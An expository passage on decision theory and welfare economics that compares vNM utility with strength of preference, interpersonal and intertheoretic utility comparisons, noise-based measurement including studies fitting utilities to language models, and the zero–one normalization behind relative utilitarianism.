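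Greaves develops this thought into a defence of Harsanyi. She first asks what could give a term like "well-being" a quantitative meaning. An operationalist requires a procedure for measuring it. Lotteries provide one, which would explain why Harsanyi didn't understand what else Sen might mean. Sen seems to have held the opposite view, that we can take the quantity as basic and know about it by introspection. Greaves rejects both views. She objects that operationalism would rule out "mass" and "force" in Newton's physics, because we can't define a way of measuring mass without using other theoretical terms such as force. And if introspection were always enough, someone could invent the word "blorg", ask whether the Prime Minister's house is blorg, and insist that the question has an answer.

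Greaves herself thinks the question may have no definite content. She illustrates this with a team carrying cubic packages through doorways, where someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but if it means twice the volume, a doorway about 26% wider is enough. Everyone agrees about which packages are bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't determine what "twice as big" means. Greaves suggests that talk of well-being was like this before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi used vNM utility to make a vague term more precise, and he didn't miss some other quantity that the term already stood for.

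Everyday judgements limit what the term could mean, but they don't help us choose between Ben's two functions. As Greaves points out, nearly everyone accepts that $100 improves a person's life more if they are very poor than if they are comfortable. Both functions imply something similar. On v, the first £25 is worth as much as the next £75, and on u it is worth more than twice as much.

Greaves also looks for rivals to the vNM scale that don't depend on it. If well-being is just happiness, we might count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain turns out to determine happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. But we have no particular reason to expect these quantities to track how much a change matters. There might be many more levels between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones, even if we would ordinarily call the two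 changes equally large. The vNM scale comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it has at least some connection with how much a change matters. She tentatively concludes that the term was indeterminate between the vNM scale and others.

This is a good reply to someone who insists that there is a true scale but can't say what fixes it. It is weaker if people can give definite and stable answers to the question we asked Ben about £25, because u could then match or fail to match those answers. Greaves could still say that such answers pick out only one of several things that "how much better" might mean. But preferences between lotteries also pick out only one, so on her argument we may call Ben's ratio of 1.5 an intensity, though we don't have to.

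### When the two functions must agree

*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (Sarin, 1982) gives conditions that Ben would have to accept for u and v to agree. They apply to an agent who ranks differences between acts, where an act may have different results in different states of the world. If, in every state, the preference difference between acts a and b equals the difference between acts a′ and b′, then the overall differences must also be equal. A key assumption behind this is that the difference between two acts in one state doesn't depend on what they have in common in the other states.

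To see what this means for Ben, suppose that he can bet on a fair coin or refuse to bet.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | £100 | £0 |
| No bet | £25 | £25 |
| Bet on tails | £0 | £100 |

If the coin lands heads, betting on heads is 5 units of v better than not betting, and not betting is 5 units better than betting on tails. If it lands tails, betting on heads is 5 units worse than not betting, and not betting is 5 units worse than betting on tails. By Sarin's condition, betting on heads must be better than not betting by as much as not betting is better than betting on tails. But the coin is fair, so Ben finds the two bets equally good. If betting on heads were better than not betting, it would also be better than betting on tails, and the same goes for worse. So Ben must find all three options equally good, which gives £25 a utility of 0.5. He can keep his utility of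 0.7 only by rejecting Sarin's condition.

Bouyssou and Vansnick reach the same result from a single condition about even chances. They assume that for every lottery there is some certain outcome that the agent finds exactly as good, which is realistic for money. Then u is a positive affine transformation of v if and only if any outcome that is as good as an even chance of x or z also lies halfway between x and z on v. Ben fails this test as well, because the sum that he finds as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing must be less than £25, say £12, but he has said that £25 is halfway.

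Even chances are enough because we can keep halving intervals. If u and v agree about the midpoint of every interval, they also agree about quarters, eighths and every other fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Such a fraction lies between any two different chances, so if the functions disagreed anywhere else, they would order some pair of outcomes differently.

The assumption about certain outcomes matters. Among P, Q, R and S, P is the only option that Ben finds as good as an even chance of two others, R and S. A value function that gave R 0, P 1, S 2 and Q 20 would pass the test, but the difference between Q and S would then be nine times the difference between S and R, whereas under u it is one and a half times. When there are few outcomes, we need a stronger condition, which compares two even-chance lotteries. The agent must weakly prefer an even chance of x or w to an even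 chance of y or z exactly when the step from y to x is at least as big as the step from w to z.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, think this stronger condition begs the question against Sen, because it comes too close to assuming that u measures differences. They try to show that u and v must agree without assuming it directly. Sen had complained that Harsanyi had no independent notion of utility for social welfare to be the sum of, so they supply one by imagining a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's v's. They assume only that each person's v ranks outcomes in the same order as that person's u. They then suppose that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that obeys the vNM axioms and the Pareto principle.

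The two people with Ben's u and v show why this is a strong requirement. The utilitarian finds three outcomes equally good because each has a total v of 10: £25 each, £100 for the first person and nothing for the second, and the reverse. By independence, a fair coin toss between the two unequal outcomes must be as good as £25 each. But the toss gives each person only a 50% chance of £100, and each would need a 70% chance to give up a certain £25. Both prefer £25 each, so by the Pareto principle it must be better than the toss. The utilitarian can't satisfy both requirements, and so can't exist if people have Ben's u and v.

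In the general proof, each person's u is some increasing function of their v. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's vNM utility is a sum of such functions, but it must also be an increasing function of the total v. Writing zᵢ for person i's v, and including any weights in the functions fᵢ, we get

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ).

If the functions are continuous and people's values can vary independently enough, this equation holds only when f and all the fᵢ are straight lines with the same slope. Each person's v is then one of their vNM utility functions. So anyone who obeys the axioms and the Pareto principle ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's v's, although Fleurbaey and Mongin don't show that the weights must be equal.

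The result answers Sen only if he accepts that a utilitarian should evaluate lotteries in this way. Someone who trusts Ben's v could deny that the Pareto principle applies to lotteries, as some philosophers do for other reasons. The argument also requires at least two people whose v's we can already add. With one person, the equation is just f(z) = f₁(z), which every increasing function satisfies, so we learn nothing from it about an agent considered alone. Greaves, by contrast, objects that if "well-being" has no definite quantitative meaning apart from vNM utility, adding a symbol for it doesn't give it one.

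### Attitude to risk or mismeasured intensity

Suppose Ben stands by both answers. Perhaps v correctly describes the intensity of his preferences, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 reflects his attitude to risk. His utilities would then exaggerate how much he cares about the first £25. We can describe this attitude separately from his feelings about money. Suppose that whenever he is indifferent between a certain sum and a lottery, he remains indifferent if we raise each sum involved by enough to add the same amount to its v. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that, if the functions are smooth, u could then either agree with v or be an exponential function of it. Allais thought that the condition forced them to agree. If Ben's u is exponential, each further 5 units of v would add only 3/7 as much to his utility as the previous 5, so the steps would be 0.7, 0.3 and about 0.13.

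The other explanation is that v is wrong, because Ben misjudged the steps or because we left something out of the outcomes. He might hate getting nothing after turning down a certain £25. An outcome should include everything the agent cares about, so getting nothing with this disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it, which is what we first asked him about. If he puts the disappointing outcome at −6⅔ on the v scale, the gamble has an average v of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−6⅔) = 5, which equals the value of £25, and the gap disappears. But we could explain away any gap by choosing a suitable number for disappointment, so the explanation is convincing only if Ben gives a figure near −6⅔ when we ask him about the disappointing outcome separately.

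Experiments haven't settled which explanation is better. Researchers have estimated v by asking people to rate outcomes, to name a sum halfway between two others, or to compare differences with some outside good. In most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review, a person's u and v differed considerably, and people who were asked about the difference attributed it to features of risky situations, which seems to support the first explanation. But estimates of u depend on which questions researchers ask and in what order. McCord and de Neufville found that u and v differed by about as much as two estimates of u made by different methods, so the difference between u and v is weak evidence that people have two different scales.

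It is also unclear what the answers mean. Allais asked people whether they would prefer inheriting 400 million over 200 million more strongly than 300 million over 100 million. The economist Mark Machina said he would respond by asking what the question meant. Bouyssou and Vansnick find it hard to deny that we often perceive more than an order, but they doubt that a rational agent could justify a difference between u and v. Such an agent might cite regret, disappointment, or pleasure in gambling, but in the models economists had built of these feelings, people violate the vNM axioms, strictly interpreted. An agent who accepts the axioms and can compare differences at all therefore seems to have little reason to reject the condition about even chances. This argument counts against Ben but doesn't prove him wrong, since he violates no axiom by having a u of 0.7 and a v of 0.5.

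### Agreement within each agent

Even if u and v agreed for every agent, we still couldn't compare the strength of different agents' preferences. Ben's judgements about differences only compare his own preferences with each other, so the unit of v is arbitrary, like that of u. Suppose he confirms that he prefers Q to S one and a half times as strongly as he prefers S to R, and Ana confirms that she is indifferent between P and R. We would then know that their vNM utilities correctly describe intensity within each agent, but we could still multiply Ana's function by 10 without contradicting anything either of them told us.

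Greaves separates this problem from the dispute over Sen's objection. She defends Harsanyi's use of vNM utility within each person but accepts that his theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which a unit of one person's well-being may count for more than a unit of another's. Harsanyi thought we could compare people by imagining ourselves in their positions, but this brings in judgements beyond each person's own preferences.

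## Comparing agents by evidence other than their choices

Neither Ben's choices nor his own judgements about his preferences fix the unit of his utility function. Someone could accept this and still think that Ben wants Q more than Ana wants P. The vNM theorem concerns only what we can infer from preferences between lotteries, and there may be facts about people that we can't infer from those preferences.

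### The case for a real fact

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr describes a view of this kind that MacAskill holds about moral theories. We can measure electric charge in coulombs or in faradays, and neither unit is more correct, but one object can still objectively have more charge than another. If strength of preference is a quantity like charge, then Ana's and Ben's utility functions are like two lists of charges in different, unlabelled units. We can compare charges within each list but not between the lists, even though there is still a fact about which charges are larger.

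We also seem to know how some comparisons between people come out. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. It plainly didn't, but multiplying Nero's utility function by a large enough number would make it do so, and nobody's choices would rule this out. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) imagines that Zara and her family are healthy, safe and comfortable, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. It seems uncontroversial that Zara is better off.

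Pivato also argues from comparisons within a single life. Someone with a good memory might correctly judge that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager. But her tastes, beliefs and moods have changed since then, so Pivato counts this as a comparison between two different minds. We make similar comparisons when we save money because we expect to get more out of it later, or when we decide whether to have psychotherapy or take an addictive drug. If people can compare their present selves with such different past and future selves, they can plausibly compare themselves with at least some other people.

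These arguments make it hard to believe that comparisons between people are always meaningless, but they don't show that we can compare strengths of preference. Zara and Juan differ in how well off they are, but choosing between P and Q requires comparing the sizes of two differences. We also have to decide what we are comparing. Pivato points out that a slave who has adapted to slavery may feel happier than a spoiled and self-pitying millionaire, although we might still judge the slave to be worse off. Zara is better off than Juan on any reasonable conception of well-being, but in harder cases the answer depends on which conception we use.

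The argument from choices about one's own future is weaker still. If Ben decides to have therapy, he acts on the preferences he has now. His wish to become calmer doesn't show whether his calmer self would want things more strongly or less. Pivato recognizes that a person's selves before and after therapy may disagree about whether it was worthwhile. He answers that we should rely on neither self's preferences and should directly compare how well off the two would be, but that is the kind of comparison we were trying to explain.

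### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's way of comparing people relies on an observer who has preferences about being one person or another. Suppose the observer, Carol, ranks being Ana when P happens against being Ben when Q happens. She has to imagine having Ana's tastes as well as Ana's circumstances, since otherwise she would only learn how much she herself would like P. Economists call such preferences extended preferences. People have roughly this kind of preference about themselves. Pivato's examples include wishing one could enjoy improvisational jazz or weren't addicted to cigarettes.

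Suppose that Carol's extended preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and that she defers to each person about that person's own life. When she compares lotteries in which she would be Ana whatever happened, she ranks them as Ana does, and likewise for Ben. She then has a single utility function W for all combinations of a person and an outcome. By the uniqueness theorem,

W(Ana, x) = a·u(x) + b and W(Ben, x) = c·v(x) + d,

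where u is Ana's utility function, v is Ben's, and a and c are positive. If we rescale W, we multiply a and c by the same number, so the ratio a/c doesn't change. That ratio is the number k by which the friend who is choosing for both of them should multiply Ana's function before adding it to Ben's.

For example, Carol might find being Ana in Q exactly as good as being Ben in R, and being Ana in P exactly as good as being Ben in S. The difference between Q and P for Ana then equals the difference between R and S for Ben. In their original utility functions, Ana's difference is 1 and Ben's is 2, so k is 2. P then totals 3 and Q totals 5, so the friend should choose Q.

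Another observer, Dan, agrees that being Ana in Q is as good as being Ben in R. But he finds being Ben in Q only as good as a 50-50 chance of being Ana in P or Ana in Q. The difference of 5 between Ben's utilities in R and Q is then half the difference between Ana's utilities in Q and P, so k is 10. P now totals 11 and Q still totals 5, so the friend should choose P.

Carol and Dan both respect all of Ana's preferences about her own life and all of Ben's about his, so studying Ana's and Ben's choices could not show that either observer is mistaken. Each observer compares Ana and Ben on a common scale, but that scale comes from the observer. If observers differ, we have to decide whose extended preferences count, which is as hard as choosing a scale in the first place.

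A defender of the proposal could reply that Carol and Dan would agree if they knew exactly what it was like to be Ana and Ben, and how the two came to have their preferences. Such knowledge would probably remove some disagreements, since people are often bad at imagining other lives. But Carol might still prefer a calm life and Dan a passionate one. If they set these tastes aside, they can rely only on Ana's and Ben's preferences about the four options, which don't rank being Ana against being Ben. We could ask Ana and Ben for their own extended preferences, but they might disagree in the same way.

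Pivato responds to the difficulty by dropping completeness. In his model, a person's state has a psychological part, which includes beliefs and desires, and a physical part, which includes health and wealth. He ranks these states by how well off the person is, but allows many pairs to go unranked. He explores several ways to build such a ranking. One starts from people's feelings of envy or pity for each other. Another assumes that each person can accurately compare only minds similar to her own, and joins these local comparisons into a larger ranking if they are consistent.

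Sen had earlier proposed using a range of possible weights for different people. If all reasonable observers put k between 0.5 and 3, the friend can choose Q, because Q has the highest total for every k below 4. The friend still can't say whether P is better than S, which depends on whether k is greater than 1. But if Carol and Dan are both reasonable, the range includes 2 and 10, and the friend can't choose between P and Q. Rough comparisons are therefore useful when the stakes are very unequal, as in Pivato's examples of taking wealth from the extremely rich to help the very poor and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. They are less useful when two people have similar amounts at stake.

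### Using a shared comparison as the unit

We wouldn't need an observer if Ana and Ben already agreed about some comparison, because we could use it to anchor both scales. Carr describes several proposals of this kind for moral theories. Ross looks for two options that the theories compare in the same way, and treats the difference between the options as equally large on each theory's scale. Tarsney looks for a shared source of value. For example, two theories might evaluate pleasure in the same way even if beauty has value in only one of them.

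Whenever Ana and Ben both have a preference between two of the four options, they disagree. But they agree about some lotteries, and we can try using these as anchors.

| Preference that Ana and Ben share | Difference for Ana | Difference for Ben | k | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of P or Q, over S | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Q |
| 20% chance of P and 80% chance of Q, over S | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11 | P |

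In both rows Ana and Ben agree about which is better, but their preferences don't show that it is better by the same amount for each of them. We add that assumption when we choose the anchor, and different anchors lead the friend to different choices.

An anchor is more convincing if two parties seem to value something for the same reason. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by average well-being. In a world with one person, the total and the average are equal, so we might assume that the two theories agree about how much is at stake there. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows what happens if someone who is unsure which theory is right uses this anchor and maximizes expected value.

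Suppose we choose an anchor population of N people. Giving each of them one more unit of well-being raises the average by 1 and the total by N, so we multiply the average utilitarian function by N to make these changes equally large. We can then use the two functions to evaluate a policy that would halve average well-being and quadruple the population. If 8 billion people have an average well-being of 10, the policy lowers the average to 5 and raises the total from 80 billion to 160 billion.

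| Anchor population | Loss on average utilitarianism | Gain on total utilitarianism | Policy has higher expected value if the probability of total utilitarianism is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80 billion | about 1 in 16 billion |
| 16 billion | 80 billion | 80 billion | 1/2 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 80 billion | 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |

With an anchor of one person, someone almost certain of average utilitarianism should still follow total utilitarianism in nearly every real decision that affects population size. With an anchor of 10¹⁰⁰ people, someone almost certain of total utilitarianism should nearly always follow average utilitarianism in those decisions.

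For any fixed population of N people, total welfare is N times average welfare, so total and average utilitarianism rank all lotteries over outcomes with that population in the same way. This is as true of worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people as of worlds of one. A world of one person may seem the natural place to set a common unit because the total and the average are equal there, but nothing in either theory determines which population size to use.

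Even when one anchor seems natural, it can give a theory enormous influence. In an example from the same paper, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The obvious anchor is the value of saving a life. But then a lie is as bad in expectation as 10⁹⁴ deaths, so this person shouldn't lie even to save billions of people. The paper calls this conclusion perverse. One could reply that the anchor is correct and that lying really is that bad if the second view is true. The example counts against the anchor only if we already think that such an improbable view shouldn't have so much influence.

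Some theories have no plausible anchor. Carr imagines one theory on which only happiness has value in itself, and another on which only cultivating virtue does. Neither contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each values only one of them in itself. She says that if the theories' values aren't comparable, we can't average them, just as we can't average 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

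Carr nevertheless calls this the "easy" problem. She thinks the existing proposals give some reason for optimism, although they all face objections. She reserves the name "hard problem" for theories that rank options without implying anything about the sizes of the differences. She favours an approach that assigns probabilities to the possible values of an option's true moral worth, whatever that is, so that we never compare two theories. This might help if exactly one theory is true, but it doesn't help the friend, because Ana and Ben both really have their preferences.

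Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, argues that we can generally compare theories about what is good, but that some plausible theories may not be precisely comparable. As with people, an imprecise comparison is enough only if every scale it allows supports the same decision. If we allowed every anchor population from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, we couldn't decide about the policy unless we were almost completely certain of one theory.

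### How reliably an agent chooses

Real agents don't always make the same choice when they face the same options, and they seem to be more consistent when they care more. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose coffee fairly often, but hardly anyone chooses a beating over a cup of tea. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this into a way of measuring differences in utility. In his model, an option's utility varies randomly around an average each time the agent considers it, and the agent chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If x has average utility μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the variations are independent and follow bell curves, then

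probability of choosing x over y = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Duncan Luce, one of the authors of *Games and Decisions*, developed a similar model, which we can write as

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)]/τ)),

where a larger τ means more random choices.

In both models, the probability depends on a difference in utility divided by an amount of noise. If we multiply an agent's utilities and noise by 10, every probability stays the same. We can therefore infer from the choices how large a difference is relative to the agent's noise, but not how large either is.

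Suppose that Ana and Ben sometimes choose the option they like less. When they choose between P and Q, Ana picks P 97.7% of the time and Ben picks Q 84.1% of the time. In Thurstone's model, the difference in utility between P and Q is then twice the size of the noise for Ana and equal to it for Ben. If they have equal noise, Ana's difference is twice as large as Ben's. Ana's utility function has a difference of 1 between P and Q and Ben's has a difference of 4, so we multiply Ana's function by 8, and P has the higher total. But the same percentages are possible if Ben's noise is four times as large as Ana's. His difference is then twice as large as hers, so we multiply her function by 2, and Q has the higher total.

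We would need a reason to think that the noise is equal. Ben's choices might be noisier because he is distracted or careless about answering questions. If he slept badly and his choices became more random, this method would imply that he had started to care less about everything. The result also depends on the model. With Luce's formula and the same τ for both agents, the same percentages make Ana's difference about 2.25 times as large as Ben's, instead of twice.

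Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour the option labelled "A", or the one labelled "B", regardless of its content. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities correctly predicted 92% of choices that hadn't been used for fitting, compared with about 50% for a simulated model that answered at random.

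The fitted utilities range from about −3 to 3. Mazeika and colleagues state no explicit unit, and their formula gives the numbers meaning only relative to the noise. Many of their findings don't depend on the unit, because they compare preferences within a single model. For example, they estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and this ratio would be the same in any unit.

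The unit matters more when we compare models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively. On a noise-based scale, this could mean either stronger preferences or less noise, and we can't tell which from the choices. The researchers also argue that different models' utilities become more similar as the models grow. One of their measures is cosine similarity, which doesn't change if we multiply all of one model's utilities by 10. Another measure, the standard deviation of the utilities that several models give to the same outcome, does change, so it means little unless the models' units match.

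With language models, the experimenter can set part of the noise through temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When a model chooses between two answers, temperature plays the same role as τ in Luce's formula. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 gives it 75% of the time at 2 and about 99% of the time at 0.5. If we assume the noise is constant, doubling the temperature therefore halves the utility difference we infer, although the model itself hasn't changed. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments. They found that utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, but multiplying one set of utilities by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another, so this test couldn't detect a change of scale.

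Later work found that a model can choose one outcome over another very consistently without working any harder for it, which is another reason not to treat reliable choices as strong preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models in the same way and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts. They told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. A model's work for an outcome it ranked highly beat its work for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models directly how important it was to perform well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they were able to do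 better.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a related point about asking language models for scores instead of choices. Turning choices into utilities requires assuming a model of how the choices arise, and using scores requires knowing what the scoring scale means. Choices and scores don't automatically share a scale, even when they come from the same system.

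An agent that strictly maximizes expected utility has no noise in its choices to measure. If Ana and Ben obey the axioms exactly, Ana always chooses P over Q and Ben always chooses Q over P, however much either of them cares. Treating them as the limit of agents whose choices become less noisy doesn't settle whose preference is stronger. As the noise shrinks towards zero, each agent's utility difference divided by its noise grows without limit. The comparison then depends on how quickly we assume each agent's noise shrinks, and their preferences don't determine that either.

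## Giving every agent the same range

If neither preferences nor other evidence gives Ana and Ben a common unit, we can still choose one by using a normalization, which is a rule that picks one utility function for each agent so that we can add the functions. The simplest normalization treats the difference between an agent's worst and best options as equally large for everyone.

### The zero–one rule

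The zero–one rule replaces an agent's utility function u with

n(x) = [u(x) − min u] / [max u − min u],

where min u and max u are the lowest and highest values of u over some set of options, the option set. The agent's worst option then has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. An agent that is indifferent between all the options has no range to divide by, so we give it 0 for everything and it doesn't affect the ranking.

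Ana's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Ben's run from 0 to 5, so we divide his by 5.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, divided by 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

P wins because the rule has the same effect as multiplying Ana's function by 5 and leaving Ben's alone, and P needs a multiplier above 4.

We get the same result whichever version of Ben's function we start from. With the one that runs from 3 to 53, S gets (23 − 3)/(53 − 3), which is 0.4 again. Ben finds S exactly as good as a 40% chance of Q with R otherwise. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) uses such chances to define strength of preference. By this definition, Ben's preference for Q over P has a strength of 0.8, because swapping P for Q is as good for him as raising his chance of his best option from 20% to 100%. Ana's preference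 for P over Q has a strength of 1, so hers is stronger.

The chances come from Ana's and Ben's preferences, but we have to assume that a given increase in the chance of one's best option matters equally to both of them. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is an ethical assumption, which treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests on ethical principle, not on scientific demonstration.

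The rule would ignore a meaningful common scale even if we had one. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), which derives a related rule for bargaining, gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. If those numbers are comparable, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person. But a rule that ignores scale must treat the case as if both people valued the item at $50.

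Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility just represents numerically how strongly they prefer things. The rule is attractive partly because everyone who isn't indifferent between all the options has a best and a worst one, however different their preferences are. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects Hausman's claim, since we could instead equalize other features of people's utility functions, such as how widely the utilities are spread around their average.

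Ted Lockhart proposed the rule for moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, the best available action on each theory has the same degree of rightness, and the worst available action on each theory has the same lower degree. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory. Lockhart's version resets the range for each decision, which can make someone's preferences cyclic across decisions.

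### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of people's utilities after applying the zero–one rule. Dhillon and Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Harsanyi's theorem had not settled how much weight each person's utility function gets, but the further axioms make the weights equal once every function runs from 0 to 1.

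Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that makes it easier to see what each axiom does. They imagine a planner who ranks lotteries for many possible combinations of people's preferences. With only the Pareto principle, a person's weight can depend on everyone's preferences. The planner might give Ben less weight because she thinks liking Q shows bad taste, or more weight because his preferences are unusual and she wants to protect minorities.

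Their second axiom, separability, rules out the extra weight for minorities. It requires the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of their best option against another's to depend only on those two people's preferences. If there are at least three people, each person's weight can then depend only on their own preferences.

The third axiom rules out the penalty for bad taste. Börgers and Choo call it invariance, and it closely resembles an axiom of Dhillon and Mertens called independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is as good for everyone. Suppose we add an option U worth 0.5 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Both find it as good as an even chance of P or Q, so it is redundant. Ben then comes to like U less, so it is worth only 1 to him. U is still redundant, because both now find it as good as an even chance of R or S. Under the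 axiom, this change must not affect how the planner trades Ana's interests against Ben's. Börgers and Choo show that, if there are enough options and enough possible preferences, each person's weight must then be the same whatever that person prefers.

Their last axiom, anonymity, requires the planner to treat everyone symmetrically, so the weights must be equal. Their theorem assumes at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't apply directly to Ana and Ben.

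Dhillon and Mertens use monotonicity and continuity instead of separability. Monotonicity requires society's ranking to move in the same direction as people's preferences. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) uses a version that applies when society is indifferent between two options and one person is indifferent among all options. If that person comes to prefer the first of the two, society must too.

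Continuity requires that small changes in people's preferences have only small effects on the overall ranking. Börgers and Choo point out that without this axiom, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. But the axiom needs a complicated definition, because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the most obvious sense. Suppose one person gives three options utilities of 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The middle option has the highest total for any positive ε, but when ε is zero all three options tie.

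The redundancy axiom replaces Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options may depend only on people's preferences between those two. Brandl shows why one might want to relax that condition. Suppose one person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and α, and another gives them 0, 1 and α. It seems reasonable to rank the third option last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1. But Arrow's condition requires the same ranking in both cases, because each person's order of the options is the same. Arrow himself wrote, in a passage quoted by Dhillon and Mertens, that we can't tell from preferences whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x unless we also look at how both compare x and y with other options.

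Brandl extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities as well as about what they want. His axioms lead to averaging people's probabilities and adding their utilities, each scaled to run from zero to one.

### A shorter argument from impartiality

Karni and Weymark add one axiom to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, the options must be equally good overall. They measure strength by the chance of a person's best option, as above. They don't need to consider how the ranking would change if people had different preferences.

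In our example, Ana ranks R joint best and Q joint worst, while Ben ranks Q best and R worst. Each person's preference between the two has a strength of 1, so this axiom implies that Q and R are equally good overall. P is just as good for Ana as R and better for Ben, so by the Pareto principle P is better than R, and therefore better than Q.

Uzi Segal argued for a similar idea earlier, in *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000). He considered ways of dividing resources. In the extreme cases, one person gets everything. If it makes no difference overall who that person is, the gap between having nothing and having everything must count equally for each person.

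Someone who thinks that Ben's range is really ten times Ana's will reject the first step and say that Q is much better than R, since Ben gains far more from the switch than Ana loses. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their arguments for this measure of strength are contentious. They defend it partly by saying that vNM utilities are simple and natural to use, but this doesn't show that different people's utilities have equal ranges.

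### An option nobody would choose

Suppose someone adds an option T, worth −1 to Ana and 0 to Ben. Ana likes T less than any other option, and Ben likes it no more than R, which was already his worst option.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, over five options | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, over five options | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

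Q now beats P, although nobody would choose T and neither person has changed their mind about the other four options. T doubles Ana's range, so the rule now multiplies her function by only 2.5 relative to Ben's. The redundancy axiom doesn't prevent this, because no lottery over the other options is as bad for Ana as T.

Ben can therefore get his way by suggesting something Ana would hate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post that compares several normalizations, questions why the worst case should matter at all and raises a similar worry that counting it could leave an agent open to extortion.

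According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing dominated options can change the result. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The paper's method computes each person's range over only the undominated options. In our example, P dominates R, and Q dominates S and T. That leaves P and Q, which tie because each is best for one person and worst for the other. P's original victory therefore also depended on R, a dominated option, because without R, Ben's worst option would have been P.

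Leaving out dominated options doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose T were worth 5.01 to Ben instead of 0. Ben would then like T slightly more than Q, so nothing would dominate it. Ana's range would again be 2, and Q would beat P by about 1.5 to 1. T would total only 1, so the friend still wouldn't choose it.

A defender of the rule can reply that T is relevant because it tells us something about Ana. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth is cured of a fatal illness under y and dies a long and terrifying death under x. The first four prefer x, but y is clearly better. To explain this using only the children's preferences, we have to consider how much worse it would be for each of those four to die than to lose a toy, even though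 nobody is proposing to let them die. In the same way, T shows that the difference between P and Q is only half of Ana's full range.

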